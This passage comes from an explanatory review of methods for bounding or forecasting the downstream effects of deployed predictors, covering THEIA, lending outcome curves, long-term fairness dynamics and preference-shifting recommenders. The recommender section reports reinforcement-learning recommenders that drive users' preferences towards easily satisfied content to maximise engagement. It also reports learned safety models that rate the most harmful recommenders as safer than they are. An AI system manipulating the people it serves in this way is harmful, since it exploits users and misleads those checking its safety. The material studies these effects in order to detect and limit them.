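Accuracy also fell from 95% to 90% as α approached zero, probably because a candidate has to differ more from the logged predictor before its improvement can be distinguished from noise. In this experiment, differing more means predicting jobs for more people who will not get them.

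Abstaining is the correct response to weak evidence, but it is least useful when a predictor has little effect on people, because such a predictor can also do little harm. At α = 0.1, a candidate that predicted jobs for 10 percentage points fewer people would worsen the average by only 0.01. The candidate in the example needs 15,000 test records because the user demands proof that it is no worse at all. If the user accepted a deterioration of up to 0.05, about 400 records would be enough.

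Weber and colleagues took τ from the records, and its sampling error also matters most at low α. With 1,000 records from the group in the example, τ has a standard error of about 0.03 at α = 0.1, three times the improvement that THEIA is meant to detect. Some of this error cancels when the candidate resembles the logged predictor, because THEIA estimates the candidate's repercussions partly from the same people. The theorem treats τ as fixed, so it does not account for this error or the cancellation.

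### The missing comparison with a response model

Weber and colleagues compared THEIA with established fairness methods that, like THEIA, rely only on observed data. They chose these because, to their knowledge, no earlier method satisfies limits on repercussions without a response model. They did not run any method that uses such a model.

This is a good reason to leave out methods that need to know the response formula in advance. It is a less convincing reason to leave out methods that estimate a response model, because an analyst could fit one to the same records that THEIA uses. In the foster-care experiment, a linear regression of the repercussion on the prediction, fitted separately for each race, would have had the right form. In the example with α = 0.1, it would have needed about 530 records to establish that predicting more jobs improves the average, compared with THEIA's 15,000.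 The regression would lose this advantage if the real response had a different form, and an experiment that varied the form could have shown how quickly the advantage shrinks as the response departs from linear.

Weber and colleagues write in the abstract that they demonstrate THEIA "using real-life data", but the features are real and the repercussions are not. A more realistic test would use data from an organisation that has already replaced one randomised predictor with another and recorded repercussions under both. Researchers could use THEIA to bound the second predictor's repercussions from the first predictor's records alone, then compare the bound with the repercussions recorded under the second.

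Other researchers would have to write much of the software for such a test themselves. Weber and colleagues had not released their code when the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, but they expected to publish a library within months. Seldonian ML's *Changelog* for the public toolkit of Seldonian algorithms listed no THEIA module in June 2026, and the toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, did not mention THEIA in September 2026. The toolkit does include importance sampling for reinforcement learning, so a programmer could probably build a similar test by treating each prediction as a one-decision sequence. Reproducing the loan experiment exactly would also require the unpublished formula. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either experiment or an application of THEIA to recorded repercussions.

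## Predicting the effect of lending rules with an outcome curve

Unlike THEIA, a response model can forecast the effect of lending to people a bank has always refused. Liu and colleagues built a simple response model and used it to compare a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow a fairness rule. The repercussion in their model is the change in a borrower's credit score, so larger values are better here.

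### From one applicant to a group's average

The model starts from ρ(x), the probability that an applicant with score x repays a loan. Repayment changes the score by a fixed amount c₊, and default changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change for an approved applicant is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set c₊ to 75 points and c₋ to −150. An approved applicant with a 90% chance of repaying then gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. Applicants break even on average when their chance of repaying is two thirds.

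Refused applicants keep the same score on average, so only approvals contribute to the group's mean change:

Δμ = Σ f(x) × π(x) × Δ(x)

Here f(x) is the share of the group with score x, and π(x) is the probability that the candidate predictor leads to approval at that score. Liu and colleagues prove that if expected profits and expected gains both rise with the score, then at any given approval rate both the bank and the group do best when the bank approves people from the highest score down. The approval rate alone then describes the lending rule for a group. Plotting Δμ against the approval rate gives the outcome curve.

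Suppose group A has five equal-sized bands of applicants, and the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Approval rate in group A | Repayment probability in the last band approved | Expected score change in that band | Bank's expected profit per loan in that band | Δμ for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +0.50 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 85% | +41.25 | +0.25 | +18.75 |
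| 60% | 70% | +7.5 | −0.50 | +20.25 |
| 80% | 15% | −116.25 | −3.25 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −127.5 | −3.50 | −28.5 |

The curve rises as long as the next applicant can expect to gain, peaks at an approval rate of 60%, and then falls. The group improves when Δμ is positive, stagnates when it is zero, and suffers active harm when it is negative, which in this example happens above an approval rate of about 77%.

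A bank that only maximises profit would approve 40% of the group, because it needs a repayment probability of 80% to break even. This leaves out the band with a 70% repayment probability, whose members would gain a little from a loan. An approval rate between 40% and about 61% is therefore better for the group than profit maximisation. Between 61% and 77%, the group still gains, but less than the 18.75 points it would gain under profit maximisation, so this range counts as relative harm.

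### How a fairness rule can overshoot

A second group, B, has five bands with repayment probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The profit-maximising bank approves 80% of group B and 40% of group A. Demographic parity requires it to approve both groups at the same rate, so the bank picks the common rate that earns the most.

Raising the approval rate from 60% to 80% earns the bank 0.75 units on each extra loan in group B and costs it 3.25 on each extra loan in group A. If group A makes up 10% of the population, the gains outweigh the losses, so the bank approves 80% of both groups. Group A's average score then falls by 3 points, which is active harm. If group A makes up 25%, the losses outweigh the gains and the bank stops at 60%, which is the best rate for group A. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if approving group A at group B's profit-maximising rate would lower A's average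 score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough share of the population.

Equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The bank approves 80% of group B, which includes 87% of that group's repayers. To include 87% of group A's repayers, it needs to approve only about 57% of the group, which raises the group's average by 20 points. Equal opportunity does well here because the two lowest bands of group A contain few repayers.

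Equal opportunity can still lead the bank to make too many loans to group A, or too few. If many of A's repayers have low scores, the bank can reach them only by also approving many people who will default, and the group's average score may fall. Suppose instead that 40% of group A would almost certainly repay and the rest almost certainly would not. The profit-maximising bank already approves nearly all of A's repayers, compared with 87% of B's, so equal opportunity pushes it to refuse some of A's. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group that the bank would otherwise approve less often. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in every setting.

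If a bank underestimates how likely group A is to repay, it approves fewer of the group's members under any of these rules than it would with correct scores. This leaves more applicants who would gain from a loan without one, and a fairness rule that raises approvals is less likely to raise them too far.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, often called the FICO data, with scores from 300 to 850. They used the data to get the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score, separately for Black and for non-Hispanic White people, and weighted the two groups at 18% and 82% of the population. They assumed the score changes of +75 and −150 and tried two values for the bank's loss on a default, 4 times and 10 times its profit on a repaid loan.

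When a default lost the bank 4 times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while profit maximisation and equal opportunity raised it by similar amounts. When a default lost 10 times the profit, no rule caused active harm. The bank then needs a repayment probability of 91% to break even, so it lends less to White applicants too, and matching their approval rate no longer means approving so many Black applicants that their average score falls.

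These results combine real score distributions with assumed changes in score. The data do not record how anyone's score changed after a loan or a refusal. The repayment rates are also a proxy, based on whether people fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. A person who keeps up with existing debts might still default on an additional loan. The experiment therefore shows that demographic parity can harm the group it is meant to protect under plausible numbers, but it is weak evidence that this happened, or would happen, at any actual bank.

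### What the curve offers and what it takes on trust

With an outcome curve, a bank can forecast the effect of an untried approval rate. It can also optimise the outcome directly instead of following a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank maximise Δμ for the disadvantaged group while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The bank then approves the group at the rate where the curve peaks, or at the highest rate the profit limit allows if that is lower. In the example, raising group A's approval rate from 40% to 60% costs the bank 0.1 units per member of the group. If the bank could give up only half that amount, it would stop at 50%.

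This advice depends on an accurate estimate of Δ(x). If repayment raised a score by 37.5 points instead of 75, the break-even repayment probability would be 80%, and the curve for group A would peak at a 40% approval rate. A bank that relied on the original curve and approved 60% would raise the group's average score by 1.9 points, while approving 40% would raise it by 5.6. The proof that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score also depends on the gain from repayment. If the bank loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, the proof requires repayment to raise the score by at least 37.5 points. With a smaller gain, some loans that are profitable for the bank lower the borrower's expected score.

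Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires an understanding of the "two-variable causal mechanism" that turns decisions into outcomes, and they leave it to future work to find lending rules that are robust to errors in the outcome model. As they point out, their approach requires less causal knowledge than earlier causal approaches to fairness, which required knowing how attributes such as gender or race affect everything else in the data. But the remaining mechanism is still hard to learn for a bank that has only seen outcomes for the people it approved.

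They still argue that "without a careful model of delayed outcomes, we cannot foresee the impact" of a fairness rule. Weber and colleagues reply that THEIA achieves the same goal "using only existing data, without having to learn models".

The reply holds for candidates that the records cover. If the bank had approved some applicants in group A's 70% band at random and recorded their later scores, it could bound the average under a 60% approval rate without assuming values for c₊ or c₋. A bank that has always refused that band must either assume a curve or run an experiment. THEIA could not have run on the FICO data either, because they contain no loan decisions or later scores.

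### From one round to the long run

Liu and colleagues study the effects of a single round of decisions. They argue that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule. But borrowers come back with changed scores, and the bank then applies its rule to a population the rule has helped shape.

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a single lending policy that leads to an acceptable state in the long run. They sort people into score categories and compute the probability of moving from category x to category k in one round:

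P(x → k) = Σ π(d | x) × ℓ(y | x) × g(k | x, d, y)

The sum runs over the possible decisions d and repayment outcomes y. Here π is the probability of the decision, ℓ is the probability of the repayment outcome, and g is the probability of ending up in category k after both. Each group has its own probabilities. Together, these probabilities form a transition model, which replaces the fixed score changes of the outcome curve.

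Under certain conditions, the distribution of scores eventually stops changing. Suppose scores are either low or high, and in each round 20% of the people with low scores move up and 10% of those with high scores move down. Whatever the starting point, two thirds of the group will eventually have high scores, because at that point equal numbers move in each direction. If a one-time subsidy lifted everybody into the high category, the share would still drift back to two thirds. If a different lending policy raised the upward rate to 30%, the long-run share would be 75%. Rateike and colleagues use this property to search for a policy. The designer specifies criteria for the long-run distribution, such as the highest profit with nearly equal opportunity, and an optimiser searches for approval probabilities that lead to a distribution meeting them.

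The population is certain to converge to a single long-run distribution if four things are true:

- The transition probabilities stay the same over time.
- A person's next category depends only on the current one and not on earlier history.
- People can get from any category to any other in some number of rounds.
- The population does not cycle through the categories in a fixed rhythm.

The third condition requires the policy to approve at least a few applicants in every category if refusals leave scores unchanged, as Rateike and colleagues usually assume. Under that assumption, people in a category that the bank always refuses can never leave it. This requirement resembles the overlap that THEIA requires, but its purpose here is to keep people moving between categories.

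In simulations that started from the FICO data, with scores sorted into four categories, the policy reached the same long-run distribution from every starting distribution tested. Its profit was only slightly lower than that of a policy that ignored fairness. A policy that the simulated bank retrained for fairness in every round ended up approving everyone. Rateike and colleagues caution that their policy can be unfair before it reaches its target, which matters to people who apply in the early rounds.

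These simulations used known dynamics. To test the method with estimated dynamics, Rateike and colleagues simulated a history of decisions from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and computed a policy from that history alone. The target was an equal-opportunity gap of at most 1 percentage point. The policy's long-run gap was 7 points, although its utility was almost the same as with the true dynamics. Ten rounds of deployment and re-estimation reduced the gap to about 1 point. In lending, a round can last years, so this correction would be slow.

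The result illustrates a limit of the convergence theorem. A population whose real dynamics meet the four conditions will settle somewhere, but it will settle at the intended target only if the estimated dynamics are right. Unlike a high-confidence guarantee, the method also does not bound the probability of missing the target.

### Where the response values come from

Rateike and colleagues had to simulate a history because most datasets used in fairness research are static. Newer work has the same problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) states that historical data do not show the effects of an algorithm's interventions, and takes the score changes for its lending experiments from Liu and colleagues. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending over time, also follows Liu and colleagues. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) starts from real census records of 24,000 people but sets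 the response to lending by hand. Borrowers who repay gain 17% of the loan amount, and default probabilities range from 25% for the poorest to 5% for the richest.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare the average gain in qualification that each group can expect over time. They separate the direct effect of decisions from delayed effects and from differences that the decisions did not cause. This helps explain why one group gains more than another, but researchers still need to know how people respond.

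The assumed values differ enough between papers to change the advice. The last column of the table shows the probability of repayment above which approving an applicant is better for the expected score than refusing. The last three rows come from *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which varied the gain from repayment.

| Source | After repayment | After default | After refusal | Approval is better above |
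|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75 | −150 | 0 | 67% |
| Rateike and colleagues | probably rises | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, small gain | +37.5 | −150 | −50 | 53% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, medium gain | +75 | −150 | −50 | 44% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, large gain | +150 | −150 | −50 | 33% |

If a default doesn't lower the borrower's score, as in the second row, the outcome curve never declines. Approving everyone is then best for the group's scores, and Liu and colleagues' central warning, that a fairness rule can lead to too many loans, no longer applies.

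Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer lending rule benefits the bank, the applicants or both, and harms neither, once the same people return with changed scores. They measured fairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group and simulated 500,000 applicants drawn from the FICO data. In all three settings, a bank that gave fairness little or no weight would have done better by giving it more. Lending to people just below the cutoff cost the bank little at first, and those who repaid came back as better customers.

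How far the bank should lower its cutoff for Black applicants depended on the assumed gain. The profit-maximising cutoff was a score of about 655. The highest cutoff that no fairer rule could beat in this sense was about 620 with the small gain, 580 with the medium gain and 550 with the large one. To act on this finding, a bank would need to know which gain was realistic. Valdrighi and colleagues leave learning the dynamics from historical data to future work.

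They also found a case in which a bank could mistake harm to applicants for success. They assumed that scores never rise, and that a default lowers a score by 150 points. As the simulated bank gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants who then defaulted, and the group's average probability of repaying fell. The bank's accuracy improved because it could correctly refuse people whom earlier loans had made worse risks. As with the hypothetical cancer centre, accuracy after deployment did not show how people fared. The apparent improvement disappeared when the bank counted only its profits and losses on the loans it made.

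Replacing these assumptions with estimates would require data on outcomes for similar people whom a bank approved and refused. First Macro Bank's lottery produced such data for applicants with scores in the middle range. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results still apply if Δμ measures well-being instead of credit scores, so the Manila survey could supply part of an outcome curve for that range. The curve for lower scores would still have to be assumed.

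## Predicting how a recommender will change its users' preferences

A bank can look up a borrower's credit score a year after a loan, but a video site's records show only what its users chose to watch, not what they have come to want. Carroll and colleagues developed a response model for this situation. Their method estimates users' preferences from their choices and simulates how they would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. It then trains a recommender to avoid unfamiliar changes. Weber and colleagues describe the setting as similar to THEIA's, but the two methods work very differently.

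The main worry is recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because the site has more content for them, so such a recommender can increase long-run engagement by shifting users towards them. A myopic recommender, which maximises engagement only at the next step, is not rewarded for planning such shifts, but it can still cause them as a side effect.

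### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step, the recommender shows a slate (a list of items) and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues represent an item as a vector x and the user's current preferences as a vector u. The user's engagement with the item is x·u. In their experiments, items and preferences are directions on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, ranging from 1 for an item that matches the user's preferences exactly to −1 for one that points the opposite way.

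The preferences belong to a hidden internal state, which may also include the user's beliefs and expectations. Carroll and colleagues do not assume how this state changes from one slate to the next. They do assume a choice model, which is a formula for how a user with given preferences chooses from a given slate:

P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) × exp(β × x·u)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, and β sets how reliably users pick what suits them. Suppose half of a slate matches a user's preferences and the other half is at a right angle to them. The user picks a matching item 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 4.

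Without this assumption, the same choices could have several explanations. If a user picks sport over news 73% of the time, β could be 1 and the difference in engagement 1, or β could be 4 and the difference 0.25. In the first case the user cares a lot whether they get sport or news, and in the second they barely care.

A neural network trained on past slates and choices takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a probability for each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network so that the items users chose receive high probabilities, which requires no direct data on preferences.

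Even with a correct choice model, different distributions over preferences can imply the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but found that it caused no trouble in their experiments, where the network could output only combinations of four bell-shaped curves around the circle. They could check this because they had created the users themselves, but a real site could not check it.

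### Simulating users under a new recommender

To forecast the effect of a candidate recommender, Carroll and colleagues start from a user's real history and extend it one step at a time:

1. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The candidate recommender chooses a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice at random, using the probabilities from the choice model.
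4. The slate and the choice join the history, and the steps repeat until the end of the horizon.

Repeating the process many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each step. After the first round, the history includes simulated choices, so an early mistake can distort later estimates. The candidate recommender may also produce sequences of slates that are rare or absent in the records. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have varied enough records, because most have run many different recommenders.

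Forecasts for existing users can miss harm that has already happened, because an earlier recommender may have shifted their preferences to an extreme. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the other uses these to estimate what the user would have come to prefer if a different recommender had been in place from the beginning.

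### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast does not show whether a change in preferences is acceptable, so Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted change with changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts". In the crudest safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. On its own, this standard would favour a recommender that prevented users' tastes from changing.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes in a user who could see all the content on the site and choose freely from it. No such user exists, so they use the changes that would happen under a recommender that picks content at random. This removes the recommender's influence over what the user sees, but a random feed is still unusual, because without a recommender most people would search for things or follow their friends' suggestions.

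The distance between a candidate's effects and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]

The sum runs over the steps. At each step, x is the item the user chose under the candidate, u is the user's preferences at that time, and u_safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Suppose a user starts at 130° on the circle and the recommender moves them to 270°. If the user picks an item at 270°, engagement is 1 under the new preferences and −0.77 under the initial ones, which adds 1.77 to the distance. If the user picks an item at 200°, halfway between the two, engagement is 0.34 under either set of preferences, so the distance is zero even though the preferences have moved by 140°. D measures whether the chosen content would also have suited the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift, so it can miss a large change in preferences.

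The training objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. If r is engagement by the user's current preferences, r₀ by the initial ones and r_rnd by those under the random recommender, then

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_rnd) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)r + ν₁r₀ + ν₂r_rnd

The penalised recommender therefore maximises a weighted average of three evaluations of the same content. Carroll and colleagues weight them equally, which means setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. An implementation needs to follow this formula rather than the paper's pseudocode, which adds the distance to the reward instead of subtracting it and so would encourage the shifts.

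Carroll and colleagues describe the safe shifts as defining a trust region, where they expect nothing to go badly wrong. Like any penalty, theirs doesn't prevent a recommender from leaving the region. The distances also come from the learned model of users, so even an upper confidence bound from a million simulated users would apply only to simulated users.

### A test on users with known preferences

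Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. These users started with preferences around 130°. The parameter β peaked at 4 for preferences at 270°, with a smaller peak of 1 at 80°. Users at 270° therefore chose suitable items most reliably and were the most engaged.

The rule for how preferences changed came from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. The simulated users expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, so a recommender could change what they wanted by repeatedly showing one kind of content.

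Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 recorded trajectories of 10 steps each and kept another 2,500 for testing. They compared its estimates with those of an oracle, which was given the true rule for how preferences changed and computed the best possible estimates from the same histories. The network did almost as well as the oracle. It also did well when the choice model had the wrong values of β, though larger errors in β made the results worse.

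A worse choice model also predicted held-out choices less accurately. A real site can observe choices, so it could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. But the test changed only the values of β and kept the correct formula. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real users can scroll past everything or close the app.

Carroll and colleagues also report that the network could forecast preferences under the random recommender, which had not produced the training data. This was a fairly easy test because, in half of the trajectories, the logged recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. About 11% of those trajectories, or some 540, should therefore contain only that slate.

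The next experiment compared recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users, using the true rule for preference change. Higher scores are better, and Carroll and colleagues treat the sum as the best available proxy for value to the user.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
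| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning achieved the most engagement by driving users' preferences towards 270°, whereas they would naturally have drifted mostly towards 80°. Users ended up choosing things that would have held almost no interest for them under their initial preferences. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

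The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this same sum, so its high score is not independent evidence that it was good for users. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below even the ordinary myopic recommender's level, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The penalised myopic recommender beat the ordinary one on all three measures, including engagement, so a site reluctant to lose 30% of its engagement might find it a better compromise. However, Carroll and colleagues warn that its behaviour was somewhat arbitrary because it did not plan ahead.

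### How far off the learned model was

A real site would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model of users. Carroll and colleagues also tested this by comparing the learned model's estimates of the sum with the true values for four reinforcement-learning recommenders.

| Recommender | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | true dynamics | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
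| Unpenalised | learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Penalised | true dynamics | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalised | learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

The learned model was good enough for training. The penalised recommender trained on it reached a true sum of 15.52, only 3% below the one trained on the true dynamics. The estimates also ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, but they reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, placing the one trained on the learned model first. Carroll and colleagues write that the relative order stayed the same, which is not quite right for all four.

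The model's errors were largest for the most harmful recommenders and made them look safer than they were. For the worst one, the model estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36, so it would have wrongly passed if the site had required at least 7. The model was therefore more reliable for choosing between recommenders than for checking one against a fixed limit.

For this recommender, the model estimated engagement at 6.49, close to the true value of 6.40. Nearly all of the error came from the comparison with the random recommender, where the model's estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. The model thus predicted that users would have liked the content if a random feed had shaped their tastes, when they would have disliked it. This is worrying because a real site can check predicted engagement against clicks but has no record of what users would have preferred under another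 recommender. Here, a site would have found the engagement estimate accurate and missed the error in the safety score.

The standard errors in these experiments were all below 0.1, so simulating more users would not have revealed the problem. Carroll and colleagues do not explain why the error was largest for the harmful recommenders. These recommenders probably led users through sequences of slates and preferences that were rare in the records.

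### What simulation adds to reweighting

Despite these errors, Carroll and colleagues' method can predict changes in preferences that nobody has measured. THEIA can limit only what a site measures, such as how often users later interact with extremist content, which is one of Weber and colleagues' examples. A site could use THEIA to limit changes in preferences if it surveyed users about their preferences and treated the answers as repercussions. Carroll and colleagues' method needs no survey, but it relies instead on an assumption about how people choose.

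Simulation can also predict the effects of an untried recommender over many steps. In half of the simulated records, the logged recommender chose at random from 72 kinds of slate at each step. The chance that it matched a particular candidate recommender's choices for ten steps in a row was about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸, so 10,000 records would almost certainly contain no match. Weber and colleagues note that the amount of data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The learned model avoids this requirement by combining what it learned from different users at different steps. This works if similar histories lead to similar changes in preferences, which the records can only partly confirm.

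### Which changes deserve trust

Even a perfect forecast does not determine which baseline to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems that can change what people want in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They found that each objective either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it often permits nothing useful.

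Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see them. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Suppose he rates the first such recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging everything by his initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob is already a believer when he first uses the system, the same rule leads to what they call lock-in, where the system tries to keep him a believer and even to win him back if he later changes his mind.

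The preferences that people would develop without the system can also be a poor guide. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable if he became one. Left alone, he would keep longing to be one, so a system that serves the preferences he would have on his own will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he comes to hate it. The 2022 recommender is less prone to this problem because one third of its objective is the user's current engagement, but a large enough gain on the other two thirds can outweigh the user's unhappiness.

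Carroll and colleagues considered a strict constraint that would rule out such trade-offs by allowing only systems under which preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, only a system that did nothing met this constraint. They also considered allowing influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This permits some clearly beneficial influence, but it blocks any change that is worse than inaction according to even one of those sets.

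Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit between these extremes. A system may change a person's preferences, but at every step the distance between the expected preferences under the system and under a baseline must stay below a cap, and the sum of these distances over all steps must stay within a budget. The baseline can depend on the context. For an educational system, it could be the influence of a human tutor.

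This is a firm limit instead of a penalty, but so far it is only theoretical. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance or the size of the budget, and a designer would still need a response model to check the limit before deployment. Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. If a recommender were equally likely to push a user to either of two opposite extremes, the user's expected preferences could stay the same.

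### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee similar results with real people. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, so learning how they change may take far more, and more varied, data. They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender, which may not happen on every site. Finally, they treat a preference as whatever explains a person's next choice, which may have little to do with what the person wants in the long run. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tried a recommender trained with their penalty on real users, but several experiments bear on the assumptions behind it.

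The most relevant experiment took place on the social network X in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the site's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but had no significant effect on which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no comparable effect.

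Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. A platform that tested its recommender by switching it off for some existing users could therefore wrongly conclude that the recommender had no influence. The result supports Carroll and colleagues' decision to estimate what users would have preferred under another recommender from the start. It also means that a response model for such a site would have to track whom users follow, as well as what they see and click.

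Other experiments suggest that recommendations can change behaviour without changing opinions, at least at first. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got a balanced mix. This changed which videos people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes, so a model that predicts viewing well may still be wrong about attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of use.

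A platform can test part of a response model by changing recommendations at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes such a test at Netflix, for a model of how recommendations affect what people watch. The experiment had eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The changes in viewing gave the researchers a model-independent estimate to compare with the model's predictions. The same kind of experiment could test what Carroll and colleagues' user model predicts about users' choices, but not what it predicts about the preferences behind them.

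To measure attitudes, researchers have to ask people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ways of ranking posts with the platforms' own rankings, among 9,386 social media users who agreed to share their activity and answer several surveys. Four of the five aimed to reduce political polarisation. Such experiments measure what a simulation has to infer, but they expose real people to each candidate ranking and can test only a few for a limited time.

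People and recommenders can also react in ways that a model trained on old records would miss. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses users who ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting, and cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically. If users started doing this only after a new recommender became more aggressive, the old records would not show it.

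The recommender may also change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign, and the platform became more engaging, even after the campaign ended. Carroll and colleagues' simulation would not capture this effect, because the candidate recommender can respond to each user's history but does not retrain on all users' responses.

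### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now simulate users with large language models instead of a learned user model. Each language model is given a person's background, reads a feed and chooses what that person would do. This requires no records from the platform, so researchers outside it can also test a new feed. But the predictions then depend on how the language model represents human behavior, rather than on dynamics fitted to users' records.

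Comparisons with human experiments suggest that these simulations often get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) used 20,000 artificial users to recreate an experiment in which Facebook showed messages about voting to 61 million people. The simulated effects were about ten times as large as those measured in the original. The researchers note that the simulation leaves out offline conversations, and that the original experiment may have underestimated the full effect.

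*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found a similar pattern for interventions that show people more news. The simulated effects matched those of an earlier human study in direction, and roughly in size per unit of additional news, but not in raw size. Moving news to the top of the feed had the largest effect, with more than four times as much engagement as two of the alternatives. Part of this effect may be an artefact of how language models process a feed. People notice the top because they scroll down from it, while a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and tends to give some positions more weight than others.

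These simulations exaggerated effects, while Carroll and colleagues' learned model underestimated the harm done by its worst recommenders. A designer therefore cannot correct for the error by assuming that simulations always err in the same direction. The news simulation researchers suggest a stricter test, publishing the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on real users. Most comparisons so far have used experiments whose results were already known, and a language model may have read about them during training.

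## Decisions in sequence: reweighted histories and estimated transition models

A website that shows one ad per visit makes a series of decisions about each user, and an early ad can affect whether the user clicks on later ones or comes back. Carroll and colleagues handle such a series with a simulation and a penalty, but their approach provides no guarantee. Other researchers have methods that guarantee, with high confidence, that a new policy will do no worse than the current one, or at most slightly worse. Some of them reweight recorded histories and others fit a transition model, but their proofs can be compared because the guarantees are nearly the same.

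At each step, the user is in a state, which is everything the policy takes into account, such as past visits and clicks. The policy chooses an action (an ad), and the user's response produces a reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A history is one user's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its value. Larger returns are better, so a guarantee here is a lower bound instead of an upper one.

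### How the weights multiply

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply to whole histories the importance weights that THEIA uses for single decisions. The weight of a history is the product of the weights of its H decisions:

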